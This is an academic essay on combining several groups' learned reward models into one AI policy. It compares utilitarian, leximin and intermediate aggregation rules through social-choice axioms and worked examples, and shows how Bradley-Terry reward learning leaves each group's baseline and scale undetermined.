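# Aggregating diverse human preferences into one policy: utilitarian and leximin rules in reward learning

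## Proofs about fairness: the principles that single out each rule

People often disagree about how an AI system should respond, yet a developer usually trains one system for all of them. The developer can ask people to compare responses and fit a separate reward model, a function that scores a response to a prompt, to the answers of each person or group. The utilitarian rule and leximin are two ways of combining those scores to choose how the system behaves.

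When a developer trains one system for several parties, each candidate policy (a rule for choosing responses, possibly at random) has a list of values v = (v₁, …, v_N), one for each party. A party is a person or group whose preferences the developer learns separately, and the policy's value to a party is the reward that party can expect when the policy answers the prompts. The utilitarian rule ranks lists by their average. Maximin ranks them by their lowest entry. Leximin does the same, then breaks ties by the second-lowest entry, the third-lowest, and so on. Economists worked out, mostly in the 1970s, which principles commit a person to each rule.

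Example 1 has three parties and three policies.

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.33 | 5 |

The utilitarian rule picks P, leximin picks R, and maximin leaves Q and R tied.

### Six axioms on small lists

Anonymity requires a rule to ignore who holds which number, so (10, 10, 1) and (1, 10, 10) rank equally. All three rules satisfy anonymity.

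Strong Pareto ranks v above w whenever v is at least as high for every party and higher for at least one. It ranks R above Q, since party 1 gains and nobody loses. Maximin violates strong Pareto because it ranks the two lists equally, as both have a lowest entry of 5. A developer who followed only maximin would therefore have no reason to choose R over Q. Leximin satisfies the principle here because, after the lowest and second-lowest entries tie, it compares the next entries and ranks R higher, with 6 against Q's 5.

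Independence of unconcerned agents requires that if a party gets the same value from both options, that value should not affect the choice between them. Suppose two parties get (2, 9) from one policy and (3, 4) from another, while a third gets z from either. Maximin favours (3, 4) if z is 10 but ties if z is 1, because the minimum is then 1 under both policies, so it violates the principle. The average and leximin both satisfy it, because adding the same value to both lists doesn't change which has the larger sum or which ranks higher when the sorted lists are compared.

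A rule is continuous if its strict rankings stay the same under small enough changes in the values. Leximin is not continuous, because it ranks (5 + ε, 5 + ε) above (5, 100) for every positive ε but below it at ε = 0. The average and maximin have no such jumps. These jumps are awkward when the values are estimates, as a later section discusses.

The last pair of axioms concerns equality. The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle favours moving a fixed amount from a better-off party to a worse-off one, provided the two do not change places. Going from (1, 9, 5) to (3, 7, 5) is such a transfer. The average stays at 5, so the utilitarian rule is indifferent, while leximin ranks the new distribution higher.

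Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, drops the requirement that the amount gained equal the amount lost. If lists v and w differ only for parties i and j, and wᵢ < vᵢ < vⱼ < wⱼ, then v is better (in a weaker version, at least as good). Moving from (1, 9, 5) to (2, 3, 5) qualifies because one party gains 1, another loses 6, and the gainer is still the worse off of the two. The average falls from 5 to 3.33, so the utilitarian rule rejects the move. Ignoring the amounts makes sense if the numbers carry only an order, since "the same amount" then has no definite meaning. A Pigou-Dalton transfer depends on that phrase, whereas a Hammond transfer can be defined by order alone. *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* builds a measure of inequality by replacing the first kind of transfer with the second, and its abstract reports that adding the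 premise "more for anyone is better" leaves leximin as the criterion.

In the table below, "weakly" means that the change never makes the list worse, and "strictly" means that it always makes the list better.

| Axiom | Average | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong Pareto | yes | no | yes |
| Independence of unconcerned agents | yes | no | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | no |
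| Pigou-Dalton transfer | weakly | weakly | strictly |
| Hammond equity | no | weakly | strictly |

The average and leximin agree on the first three rows and differ on the rest. The theorems show that the disagreement is sharper than the table suggests, because a very small addition to the shared axioms is enough to exclude one of the two rules.

### From equity to leximin

Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule satisfying anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) restate the result and make one more condition explicit, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the parties' values for those two. Together with strong Pareto, this condition makes the labels of the options irrelevant, so the argument can use the lists of values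 alone.

The proof chains together conflicts between two parties at a time. Example 1 is enough to show it. Start from P and move to R like this:

(10, 10, 1) → (4.5, 10, 2) → (4.5, 4.5, 3) → (6, 5, 5)

In the first step, party 3 gains 1 and party 1 loses 5.5, but party 3 is still worse off than party 1, so Hammond equity counts the step as an improvement. The second step does the same with party 2 in place of party 1. In the third step everyone gains, so strong Pareto applies, and R therefore beats P. The same method works with more parties. It starts at the lowest rank where the two lists differ and raises the party at that rank in small steps, each of which also lowers one better-off party below its target. Anonymity covers the case where different parties hold the same rank in the two lists.

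The same argument works however far the better-off fall. If parties 1 and 2 had started at 10,000, the same three steps would still have led to R. Hammond (1979) generalizes this in *Equity in Two Person Situations*. If a society chooses equitably whenever all but two people are indifferent, then under independence and with no restriction on people's welfare functions, it always chooses equitably in the same sense. The senses covered include the lexicographic version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst-off. Under these conditions, readers who accept the two-person judgement, which many will find mild, must also accept the corresponding verdict for a society of a thousand people.

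The axioms have to hold even for lists of values that no trainable policy would produce. The chain passes through (4.5, 10, 2) and (4.5, 4.5, 3), which may be such lists. Someone who accepts Hammond equity only for trade-offs that actually arise can therefore avoid the conclusion, but they would then have to explain where the principle stops applying.

A separate route to leximin starts from which comparisons between people's utilities are meaningful. If none are, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and the only rules that satisfy independence and strong Pareto are dictatorships, in which one individual's strict preferences always prevail. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that giving each individual a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of that individual's gains are meaningful, does not help if the scales are unrelated. Separately fitted reward models therefore need some assumption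 linking their scales before any fair rule is available, however precisely each one measures its own party's preferences.

Under level comparability, we can say which party is worse off but not whose gain is larger, so applying the same increasing function to everybody's values must leave the ranking unchanged. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if this condition holds along with anonymity, strong Pareto and the two independence axioms, then in conflicts between two parties where one is worse off either way, either the worse-off party always wins or the better-off party always does. This is because an increasing function can change the relative sizes of gains and losses. For example, moving from (1, 9) to (2, 3) gives the worse-off party a gain of 1 and the other a loss of 6. A function that leaves 1 and 9 unchanged but sends 2 to 8 and 3 to 8.5 turns these into a gain of 7 and a loss of 0.5,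 yet the ranking must stay the same. The ranking therefore can't depend on the sizes of the gain and loss, and the same side must win every time. If the better-off side wins, the rule is leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which compares the highest entries first. Adding an axiom that only rules out leximax gives leximin.

The economist Amartya Sen also derived leximin from axioms in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), and noted that his derivation was closely related to Hammond's and to d'Aspremont and Gevers's. Several people reached the same result within a couple of years, which is some reassurance that it does not depend on one odd formulation.

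### From comparable gains to the average

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, the oldest of these results, uses lotteries. Suppose that every party ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the social ranking does too, and that society is indifferent whenever all the parties are. Then social utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant. To prove this, first note that the indifference condition makes social utility depend only on the list v of the parties' utilities. A coin toss between two options puts each party's utility, and social utility, halfway between its values for those options. A function of v that preserves all such mixtures must be a weighted sum of the entries of v, plus a constant.

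If society's preferences also satisfy strong Pareto, the weights are positive. They need not be equal, and "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes a common unit for the parties' utilities, because the choice of scales determines which sum equal weights produce.

Harsanyi's setting resembles this report's, since a policy can randomise and its value is already an expectation. Applying leximin to those values conflicts with his premise that society maximises expected utility. For example, leximin ranks two policies worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, but ranks a coin toss between them, worth (0.5, 0.5), above both. An expected-utility maximiser cannot prefer a toss between two equally good outcomes to the outcomes themselves. Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to object to Harsanyi, arguing that the toss gives each person a fair chance and that a reasonable society might care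 about that. Whether the example counts against leximin or against the premise depends on how much one values that fair chance.

d'Aspremont and Gevers reach the unweighted sum without lotteries. They keep independence of irrelevant alternatives, strong Pareto and anonymity, and assume unit comparability, under which gains can be compared between parties and levels cannot. Formally, one may add a different constant to each party's values, and multiply everyone's by a common positive factor, without changing the ranking. These four conditions characterise the utilitarian rule. The result adapts one that John Milnor had proved about decisions under uncertainty.

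Example 1 again shows why it holds. Subtracting 6 from party 1's values, 5 from party 2's and 5 from party 3's turns the comparison of P with R into (4, 5, −4) against (0, 0, 0). The list (4, 0, −4), whose entries sum to zero, ties with (0, 0, 0), because adding 4 to party 3's values turns the two lists into (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4), which are rearrangements of each other and so tie by anonymity. By strong Pareto, (4, 5, −4) beats (4, 0, −4), so P beats R.

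Both arguments are valid, yet they reach opposite verdicts on the same two policies. The leximin argument compares utility levels at every step ("party 3 is still behind"), while the utilitarian argument discards them at the first step. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's list of axioms, the two rules differ only on which comparisons between people are allowed, and both are compatible with all the others. They add that the average's lack of concern for how utility is distributed is built into the assumption about units. Anyone who objects to that lack of concern should therefore object to the assumption.

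D'Aspremont and Gevers challenge their own theorem by asking why anyone would allow one kind of comparison between people and forbid the other. They think that once comparisons between people are allowed, it is natural to assume that levels and gains are both comparable. The ranking then only has to stay the same when all values are shifted by a common amount and rescaled by a common factor. They close by asking which rules remain under that assumption.

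*A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (Maskin, 1978) proves that, under full comparability, the utilitarian rule is the only one that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, strong Pareto, anonymity, independence of unconcerned agents and continuity. By Gérard Debreu's theorem on separable orderings, continuity and independence of unconcerned agents imply that the ranking follows a sum g₁(v₁) + … + g_N(v_N). Anonymity makes all the functions the same increasing g. This g could still be curved, with extra weight on low values, but full comparability forces it to be linear.

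Fix g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and let u be the value at which two parties at u tie with one party at 0 and one at 1, so that g(u) = ½. Shifting and rescaling everyone's values must preserve that tie, so for any b < a, the g-value of b + u(a − b) is halfway between g(a) and g(b). Taking 0 and u as the two points gives g(u²) = ¼, and taking u and 1 gives g(2u − u²) = ¾. Taking u² and 2u − u² then gives g(3u² − 2u³) = ½. Since g(u) is also ½ and g is increasing, 3u² − 2u³ = u, and the only solution strictly between 0 and 1 is u = ½. The midpoint of any two values therefore has a g-value halfway between theirs, and because g is continuous, it must be a straight line.

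Maskin stresses that this theorem depends heavily on continuity. Leximin satisfies every other condition, including full comparability. When levels and units are both meaningful, the choice between the two rules is therefore a choice between continuity and Hammond equity. Deschamps and Gevers (1978) drop continuity in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*. They show that under full comparability, any rule that satisfies the shared axioms and the ban on leximax is either leximin or weakly utilitarian. A weakly utilitarian rule always prefers the larger total but may break ties in some other way. The intuition is that if a large enough loss to a better-off party can ever outweigh a gain to a worse-off one, there is a rate of exchange between them, and only a one-for-one rate is unaffected by every shift, rescaling and change in the bystanders.

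Of these results, I think the joint one is the most uncomfortable for anyone hoping to compromise.

A rule that gives the worse-off extra but limited weight cannot satisfy all of the axioms, and the two families in current use do not satisfy full comparability.

### Two families that join the rules

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study how to learn party-specific rewards from a fixed set of comparisons and then choose one policy. They measure welfare by the power mean of the parties' values:

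W_α(v) = ((1/N) Σ vᵢ^α)^(1/α), for α ≤ 1 and α ≠ 0

The power mean equals the average at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity. At α = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, which lies between the two rules. In Example 1, the power mean is higher for P when α is above about 0.25 and higher for R when α is below that, so Nash welfare selects R.

Nash welfare requires positive values, so its choice can depend on where zero is set. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep the values above zero. The constant cancels out of every comparison between two responses, so it can't be inferred from preference data, and they acknowledge that different constants may change which policy is chosen. In Example 1, adding 10 to every entry changes P to (20, 20, 11) and R to (16, 15, 15). The products are then 4,400 and 3,600, and Nash welfare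 now picks P.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use an exponential family (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback):

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) log((1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ)), for α ≠ 0

They define it as the average at α = 0. They apply the formula to the parties' rewards for each response and then take the expectation, whereas Zhong and colleagues apply theirs to the expected values. The algebra is the same for any list of numbers, so Example 1 applies to both.

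For negative α the exponential aggregate stays close to the minimum, and a short derivation shows how close. Let m be the lowest entry. Every term exp(α rᵢ) is at most exp(αm), so their average is at most exp(αm). One of the terms equals exp(αm) and the others are positive, so the average is at least exp(αm)/N. Taking logarithms and dividing by the negative number α reverses the inequalities:

m ≤ Agg_α(r) ≤ m + (log N)/|α|

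With three parties and α = −1, the aggregate exceeds the minimum by at most 1.10. With α = −0.1, this bound grows to 11, which is useless because it is larger than the whole range of values in Example 1.

The switch from P to R comes where the two aggregates are equal. Write β for −α. The condition is

2e^(−10β) + e^(−β) = e^(−6β) + 2e^(−5β)

The equation's only nonzero solution is β ≈ 0.173. The exponential family therefore picks P for every α above about −0.17 and R for every α below it. This threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 moves it to about −0.017, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it.

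Power means rank policies the same way when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive number, but the ranking can change when the same number is added to everyone's utility. The reverse is true of the exponential family. Both families are continuous, anonymous and separable at finite non-zero α, and Maskin's theorem shows that the only such rule unaffected by both changes is the average. Maskin mentions a reason not to require a rule to be unaffected by both, which goes back to Sen. There may be a level of utility below which misery dominates, and adding a number that carries people across it ought to matter. Nobody has identified such a level for the output of a reward model.

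As α goes to minus infinity, the aggregate converges to the minimum, which ties Q with R, so the limiting rule is strictly speaking maximin, although Park and colleagues describe it as leximin-based. At every finite α, however, the aggregate ranks R above Q, because every party's reward affects it. If δ is the gap between two lists at the lowest rank where they differ, any α below −(log N)/δ ranks the two exactly as leximin does, since the term for that rank then outweighs the terms for all the better-off ranks combined. For a finite set of policies, a sufficiently negative α therefore reproduces the whole leximin ranking. How negative α must be depends on the smallest gap, which nobody knows before learning the rewards.

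Park and colleagues also claim that their family, up to increasing transformations, is the only one satisfying six axioms: monotonicity (strong Pareto), symmetry (anonymity), continuity, independence of unconcerned agents, translation independence and the Pigou-Dalton principle. They don't restrict the sign of α, but the claim fails when α is positive, because exp(αr) is then convex and spreading rewards apart raises the aggregate. For example, with α = 1, moving one unit from the better-off party in (0, 2) to get (1, 1) lowers the average of the exponentials from 4.19 to 2.72, so an equalising transfer reduces the aggregate. As α grows, the aggregate approaches the reward of the best-off party. At α = 0 the transfer changes nothing, which satisfies the weak form of the principle but not the strict form that Park and colleagues state. Only negative α satisfies all six axioms as the paper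 evidently intends them.

Two of the printed definitions also need correction. The condition for a Pigou-Dalton transfer keeps the difference between two parties' rewards constant, but it should keep their sum constant. Translation independence, as printed, allows a different constant for each party, which excludes every member of the family except the average. For example, the aggregate at α = −1 ranks R above P, but adding 10 to party 3's rewards alone gives (6, 5, 15) and (10, 10, 11), which reverses the ranking. The definition should use the same constant for every party. Zhong and colleagues make the same distinction for power means: only the average is unaffected by changes to each party's own zero point, and only Nash welfare is unaffected by changes to each party's own scale. They also restrict α to at most 1, which ensures that Pigou-Dalton transfers never count as losses.

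Despite these slips, Park and colleagues' method is still usable at zero and negative α. But the slips do mean that the fairness axioms don't support the positive values of α, which the paper also tries in its examples of generated summaries.

### Objections to each rule, and the replies

If P is chosen over R, party 3 loses four units and the others gain nine. Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that justifying such a choice by its net gain treats separate people as if they were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, whereas party 3 gets nothing in return for its loss. The objection is especially strong when the parties are persistent groups and the values already average over all prompts, because the losses then do not even out over time.

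Harsanyi replied that an impartial person, with an equal chance of being any of the parties, would maximise average utility. He also held that people concerned about unequal incomes should not add a separate concern about unequal welfare, because the utilities already reflect that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept this when the only question is how to divide income, since diminishing marginal utility then leads the utilitarian rule to give equal shares to otherwise identical people.

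The reply is weaker when people differ in more than their names. In Sen's well-known 1973 counterexample, a person with a disability gets half as much welfare as others from any given income. The utilitarian rule gives that person less income because money produces more welfare for others, which adds to the person's disadvantage. Sen also argued that Harsanyi's theorem concerns numbers that represent choices among lotteries, and that treating those numbers as amounts of welfare requires a further premise. Interpreting rewards learned from comparisons this way requires a similar premise, which the next section examines.

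The standard objection to leximin is that it is too extreme. Suppose there are 100 parties and two policies. The first policy gives one party 1 and everyone else 100, while the second gives that party 1.01 and everyone else 2. Leximin picks the second. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe the rule as a dictatorship of a rank, because whoever occupies the lowest position that is not indifferent decides for everyone. In his 1975 critique of Rawls, Harsanyi gave the example of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. A rule based only on the welfare of the worst-off gives the drug to the patient with cancer.

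Rawls replied that such lopsided trade-offs were unlikely in a reasonably just society, where improving the prospects of the worst-off tends to help those just above them too. He also confined the principle to the basic structure of society, saying in 1974 that it was not meant for small-scale decisions such as a doctor's treatment of patients. *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* states the principle in terms of social and economic inequalities attached to roles and offices, and the life situation of the least advantaged group, which supports this restriction. Harsanyi thought it implausible that basic moral principles should change with the size of the problem.

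Neither answer transfers easily to reward learning. An assistant that many people consult is somewhat like an institution, which is a reason to borrow the principle. But it mostly provides help with particular tasks, and a party with a low learned reward may just be hard to please. Rawls also had an argument that lopsided trade-offs would be rare in his society. There is no such argument for policies, and an optimiser searching a large set of them could well find some that make these trade-offs.

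A moderately negative α avoids the worst of both objections. In the case with 100 parties, the exponential family keeps the policy that gives 99 of them a reward of 100 until α falls below about −7.3. In Example 1, it protects party 3 once α is below about −0.17. Any α between these two values gives the answer that most people would probably want in both cases. The axioms do not determine which α to use, and both thresholds change with the units of reward.

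## What comparisons can reveal about who is worse off

Example 1 supplies a finished table of values. A developer has to estimate such a table from human comparisons, usually by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to each party's answers. Under this model, the chance that party i prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x is

Pr(y beats y′) = σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Each party's answers depend only on differences between that party's own rewards. Maximin and leximin require comparisons between parties, such as whether party 3 is worse off under P than party 2 is under R, but no party ever answers such a question.

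### The constant that cancels

Adding a number cᵢ(x) to all of party i's rewards for prompt x doesn't change the difference between any two of them, so the probability of each comparison outcome stays the same. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against interpreting a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

Datasets normally pair responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, the model can place items on one scale only if comparisons connect them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would link one party's constants across prompts, but would still leave one free constant per party, since no party's answers depend on another's rewards.

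Adding cᵢ(x) to party i's reward raises that party's value under every policy by the same amount, the average of cᵢ(x) over the prompts. The average across parties therefore also rises equally for every policy, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same. The maximin ranking, which compares policies by the lowest value any party receives, may change, even if each party's constant is the same for every prompt.

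To see this, treat the policies in Example 1 as three responses to one prompt, and add 4 to all of party 3's rewards.

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 5 |
| R | 6 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 5 |

After 4 is added to each of party 3's values, party 3 still prefers R to P with probability σ(4), or about 0.98. The sums, which were 21, 15 and 16, each rise by 4, so the utilitarian rule still picks P. Maximin had excluded P and now ties all three policies. Leximin switches from R to P, because P's second-lowest value is 10 and R's is 6. If 5 were added instead of 4, maximin would pick P outright. More data would not show which table is correct, because the old and new tables predict exactly the same answers.

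The same change alters the result in a two-party example from Zhong and colleagues. Party 1 values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and party 2 values them at 0, ½ and 1. Maximin picks B, the apparent compromise. If we add 1 to party 2's rewards, the reward pairs for A, B and C become (1, 1), (½, 1½) and (0, 2), and maximin picks A, party 1's favourite. Any constant above ½ has this effect, so B is the fair choice only if the developer has lined up the two parties' scales correctly.

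### Strong preferences and consistent answers

People also differ in how consistently they answer. We can allow for this by multiplying the reward difference by a positive number βᵢ, which the literature calls the inverse temperature:

Pr(y beats y′) = σ(βᵢ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y′)))

A party with a high β rarely chooses the response it likes less. The data depend only on β times the difference in reward between the two responses, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Standard fitting sets β to 1 for everyone, so the reward it learns for party i is βᵢrᵢ rather than rᵢ.

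Suppose party 3's learned rewards for P, Q and R are 3, 15 and 15, three times the numbers in Example 1. If party 3 really cares that much, the sums are 23, 25 and 26, and the utilitarian rule picks R. But party 3 may instead have rewards of 1, 5 and 5 with a β of 3, in which case P has the highest sum. Both explanations predict the same answers to comparisons. The utilitarian choice switches from P to R once the multiplier on party 3's Example 1 rewards passes 2.25.

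The multiplier also affects leximin's choice. At a multiplier of 6, P is worth (10, 10, 6) and R is worth (6, 5, 30). The two rules swap their original choices: the utilitarian rule now picks R, by 41 to 26, while leximin picks P, whose lowest value is 6 against R's 5. The utilitarian rule switches because a large multiplier increases party 3's loss from P, and leximin switches because it also raises party 3's value under P above party 2's value under R.

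Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show how the Bradley-Terry model hides this problem. They give each response a mean reward and a noise level. The comparison probability then depends on the difference in means divided by the combined noise, so multiplying all the means and noise levels by the same positive number leaves the probability unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this ambiguity by assuming in advance how noisy people's judgments are.

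*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the difficulty also arises with single comparisons. In its model, people may attend more closely to some pairs than to others, and may lean by default towards one option. For any proposed rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. Even without defaults, any rewards that rank the options correctly can reproduce the data, given suitable attention levels. A bigger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot recover the rewards.

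When the party is a group, disagreement among its members acts like noise. If 80% of the members always choose R and 20% always choose P, the fitted gap between R and P is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The gap is the same if every member mildly prefers R and chooses it 80% of the time. So the utilitarian rule gives less weight to a divided group, however strongly its members feel.

Large gaps are also hard to measure, even when β is known. A party with a gap of 4 chooses R over P 98.2% of the time, and a party with a gap of 12 does so 99.9994% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, a party with a gap of 4 has a 40% chance of choosing R every time. If it did, its answers alone would set no upper limit on the gap, so the estimate would depend on the bound or penalty the developer had placed on large rewards.

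*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues against inferring importance from choice frequencies at all. Nearly everyone will choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone will choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The frequencies are about equal, but the second choice matters far more.

The scale of rewards matters little in ordinary training with one reward model. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that multiplying a single linear utility function by a positive number doesn't change the set of policies that training can produce, because adjusting the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model can offset the change. With several parties, multiplying one party's rewards changes its influence relative to the others, and adjusting the penalty can't undo that.

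### What each rule borrows

The utilitarian rule assumes unit comparability, meaning that gains in welfare can be compared across people. Setting β to 1 for everyone makes this assumption by treating one unit of answering noise as worth the same amount of welfare to each party. Francis Edgeworth proposed a similar unit in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he counted just-noticeable increments of pleasure as equal across people. Researchers still rely on the assumption. For example, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) derive their welfare guarantees for users who all have the same β and whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1.

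Leximin requires level comparability, which means being able to tell who is worse off. An ordering of levels across parties would be enough, but learned rewards don't provide one. The usual way to construct it is to choose a constant and a scale for every party, so in practice leximin needs the constants in addition to everything the utilitarian rule needs.

The number of constants the rule needs depends on where the developer applies it. Zhong and colleagues' formula, applied to expected values, needs one constant per party. Park and colleagues apply their formula to each response, so it needs one constant per party for every prompt. If a party's constants are right on average but wrong on particular prompts, a rule applied to each response will protect that party on the wrong prompts.

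### Conventions for setting the levels

Developers can choose the constants in several ways. The table applies seven of them to Example 1 and gives the lowest party value under each policy. The choice is among P, Q and R only, without randomising. All rows except min-max scaling keep the example's original scales.

| Convention | What it makes equal for all parties | P | Q | R | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
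| Shared constant | The zero of the reward model | 1 | 5 | 5 | R |
| Lowest reward set to 0 | The worst response | 0 | 0 | 0 | P |
| Log choice probabilities | The sum of exponentiated rewards | −4.70 | −5.02 | −5.01 | P |
| Gain over random choice | The average response | −2.67 | −2 | −1.67 | R |
| Gain over P | Policy P | 0 | −5 | −5 | P |
| Min-max scaling | The best and the worst response | 0 | 0 | 0 | P |
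| Regret, with a minus sign | The best response | −4 | −5 | −5 | P |

Zhong and colleagues write each party's reward as θᵢ·φ(x, y) + C₀, where φ is a list of features of the prompt and response, θᵢ holds party i's weights on them, and C₀ is the same for everyone. The size of C₀ can change the choice under Nash welfare, as we saw earlier, but not under the utilitarian or maximin rules, because it raises every party's value equally. Maximin does rely on the assumption that everyone has the same C₀.

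That assumption is less neutral than it looks, because the features may come from a pretrained model's internal representation, where the position of zero is arbitrary. Adding a fixed vector b to every φ leaves the differences between responses unchanged, so the same weights still explain the comparisons. But it raises party i's rewards by θᵢ·b, which differs from party to party. As long as party 3's weights aren't a combination of the other two parties' weights, some b adds 4 to party 3's rewards and nothing to the others', and we have already seen that this shift changes leximin's choice.

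Park and colleagues assume that all labelers share a lower bound on their rewards. They use this assumption in a theorem that combining the labelers' rewards is equivalent to combining their probabilities of choosing each response. If the bound means that every labeler's worst response has the same reward, we get the second row of the table.

Giving every labeler the same minimum reward isn't enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose two labelers' rewards for two responses are (0, 1) and (0, 2), and α = 1. Averaging their choice probabilities gives the second response a probability of 0.806, while combining the rewards first gives 0.835. The two procedures agree if the exponentials of the rewards have the same sum for every labeler, which amounts to using the logarithms of choice probabilities as rewards. Under that convention, a party's reward for a response depends on how many other good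 responses are available. Party 3 likes Q and R equally, so it can't choose either with a probability above one half, and adding a near-copy of R would lower both probabilities further.

Park and colleagues also mention Nash's bargaining rule, which subtracts each party's lowest reward before multiplying the results. It needs no comparison between parties because the constants cancel in the subtraction and Nash welfare already ignores each party's scale. If we may randomise among the policies of Example 1, it gives P a probability of about 63% and R about 37%, whatever the constants and scales. The result still depends on which response is the worst available.

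**Gain over a reference policy.** Park and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the reward of a reference policy, but only after combining the parties' rewards. For any given set of rewards, this subtracts the same number from every policy's score, so it doesn't affect who is worst off. Setting a baseline for each party's level of reward requires subtracting that party's own reference value before combining.

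*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring each person's welfare against a random choice between two options. Its formula uses only differences between options, so the constants cancel, and protection of the worst-off follows as a special case of limits on individual harm. This approach assumes that a random choice leaves everybody equally well off. The random baseline also makes the result depend on which policies are available. With P, Q and R available, leximin chooses R. If we remove Q, which is never better than R for anyone, leximin chooses P instead, because the lowest gain is now −2 under P and −2.5 under R.

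The reference could also be an existing model, such as the one the developer had before preference training. If the developer can keep that model, doing so gives every party a gain of zero, so maximin will never choose a policy that leaves any party worse off. This may be attractive when the existing model is a reasonable status quo, but if it already favours some parties, the rule preserves their advantage.

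**Min-max scaling** subtracts a party's lowest reward and divides by its range, so its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1. This sets both the constant and the scale. Theorists often make a weaker assumption of the same kind. For example, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines welfare loss for rewards between 0 and 1 but doesn't require every annotator's rewards to reach both ends. Full min-max scaling removes real differences in how much people care. A party with rewards of 1, 1.04 and 1.04 is almost indifferent, but after scaling it has 0, 1 and 1, the same as party 3. The scale also depends on the highest and lowest reward estimates, which are often the least reliable.

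**Regret.** A party's regret is what it loses compared with its own best policy:

Regretᵢ(π) = max over π′ of Vᵢ(π′) − Vᵢ(π)

where Vᵢ(π) is the value of policy π to party i. The developer then minimises the largest regret. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same formula when a developer is unsure which of several reward functions describes a single task. Here, each party takes the place of one reward function. In Example 1 the regrets are (0, 0, 4) under P and (4, 5, 0) under R, so the rule picks P, whereas maximin with a shared constant excludes it. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so whether party 3's loss is acceptable depends only on the convention.

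Adding a constant to a party's rewards doesn't change its regret, but rescaling them does. Multiplying party 3's rewards by 3 raises its regret under P to 12, and the choice moves to R. Brodkey and colleagues instead divide the best welfare a group could get by the welfare it does get. Rescaling leaves this ratio unchanged, but adding a constant can change which policy it favours. In Example 1, the largest ratio is 5 under P and 2 under R, which favours R. Adding 4 to party 3's rewards lowers the largest ratio under P to 1.8, which favours P.

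Regret also faces a moral objection. A party that finds even the best available response useless has no regret when it gets that response, so the rule counts it as fully satisfied. The outcome can also depend on policies that the rule rejects. Suppose we add a fourth policy to Example 1, worth 7 to party 3 and nothing to the others. The largest regret under this policy is 10, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises party 3's regret under P to 6, which moves the choice from P to R. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions behind the theorems on leximin. Of the conventions in the table, only the shared constant and the gain over a fixed policy satisfy that condition.

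I would therefore not call a learned policy "maximin" without saying which convention produced the levels.

### Asking for more than comparisons

Richer data could replace some of these conventions. Most recent proposals measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, which helps set the scale of each person's reward function but doesn't determine its additive constant.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labelers reported that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than making a plain comparison. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This is good evidence that the amounts carry information about how strong the labelers' preferences were, although the payments were hypothetical.

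Payment amounts are harder to compare between people. A given sum usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so adding up raw payments would favour the rich. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, reasoning that multiplying a reward by a constant is harmless. That holds for a single reward function, but rescaling each labeler separately gives those with mild preferences the same spread as those with strong ones. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the issue by treating the developer's preferences as the target, so their method is not meant to weigh one person against another.

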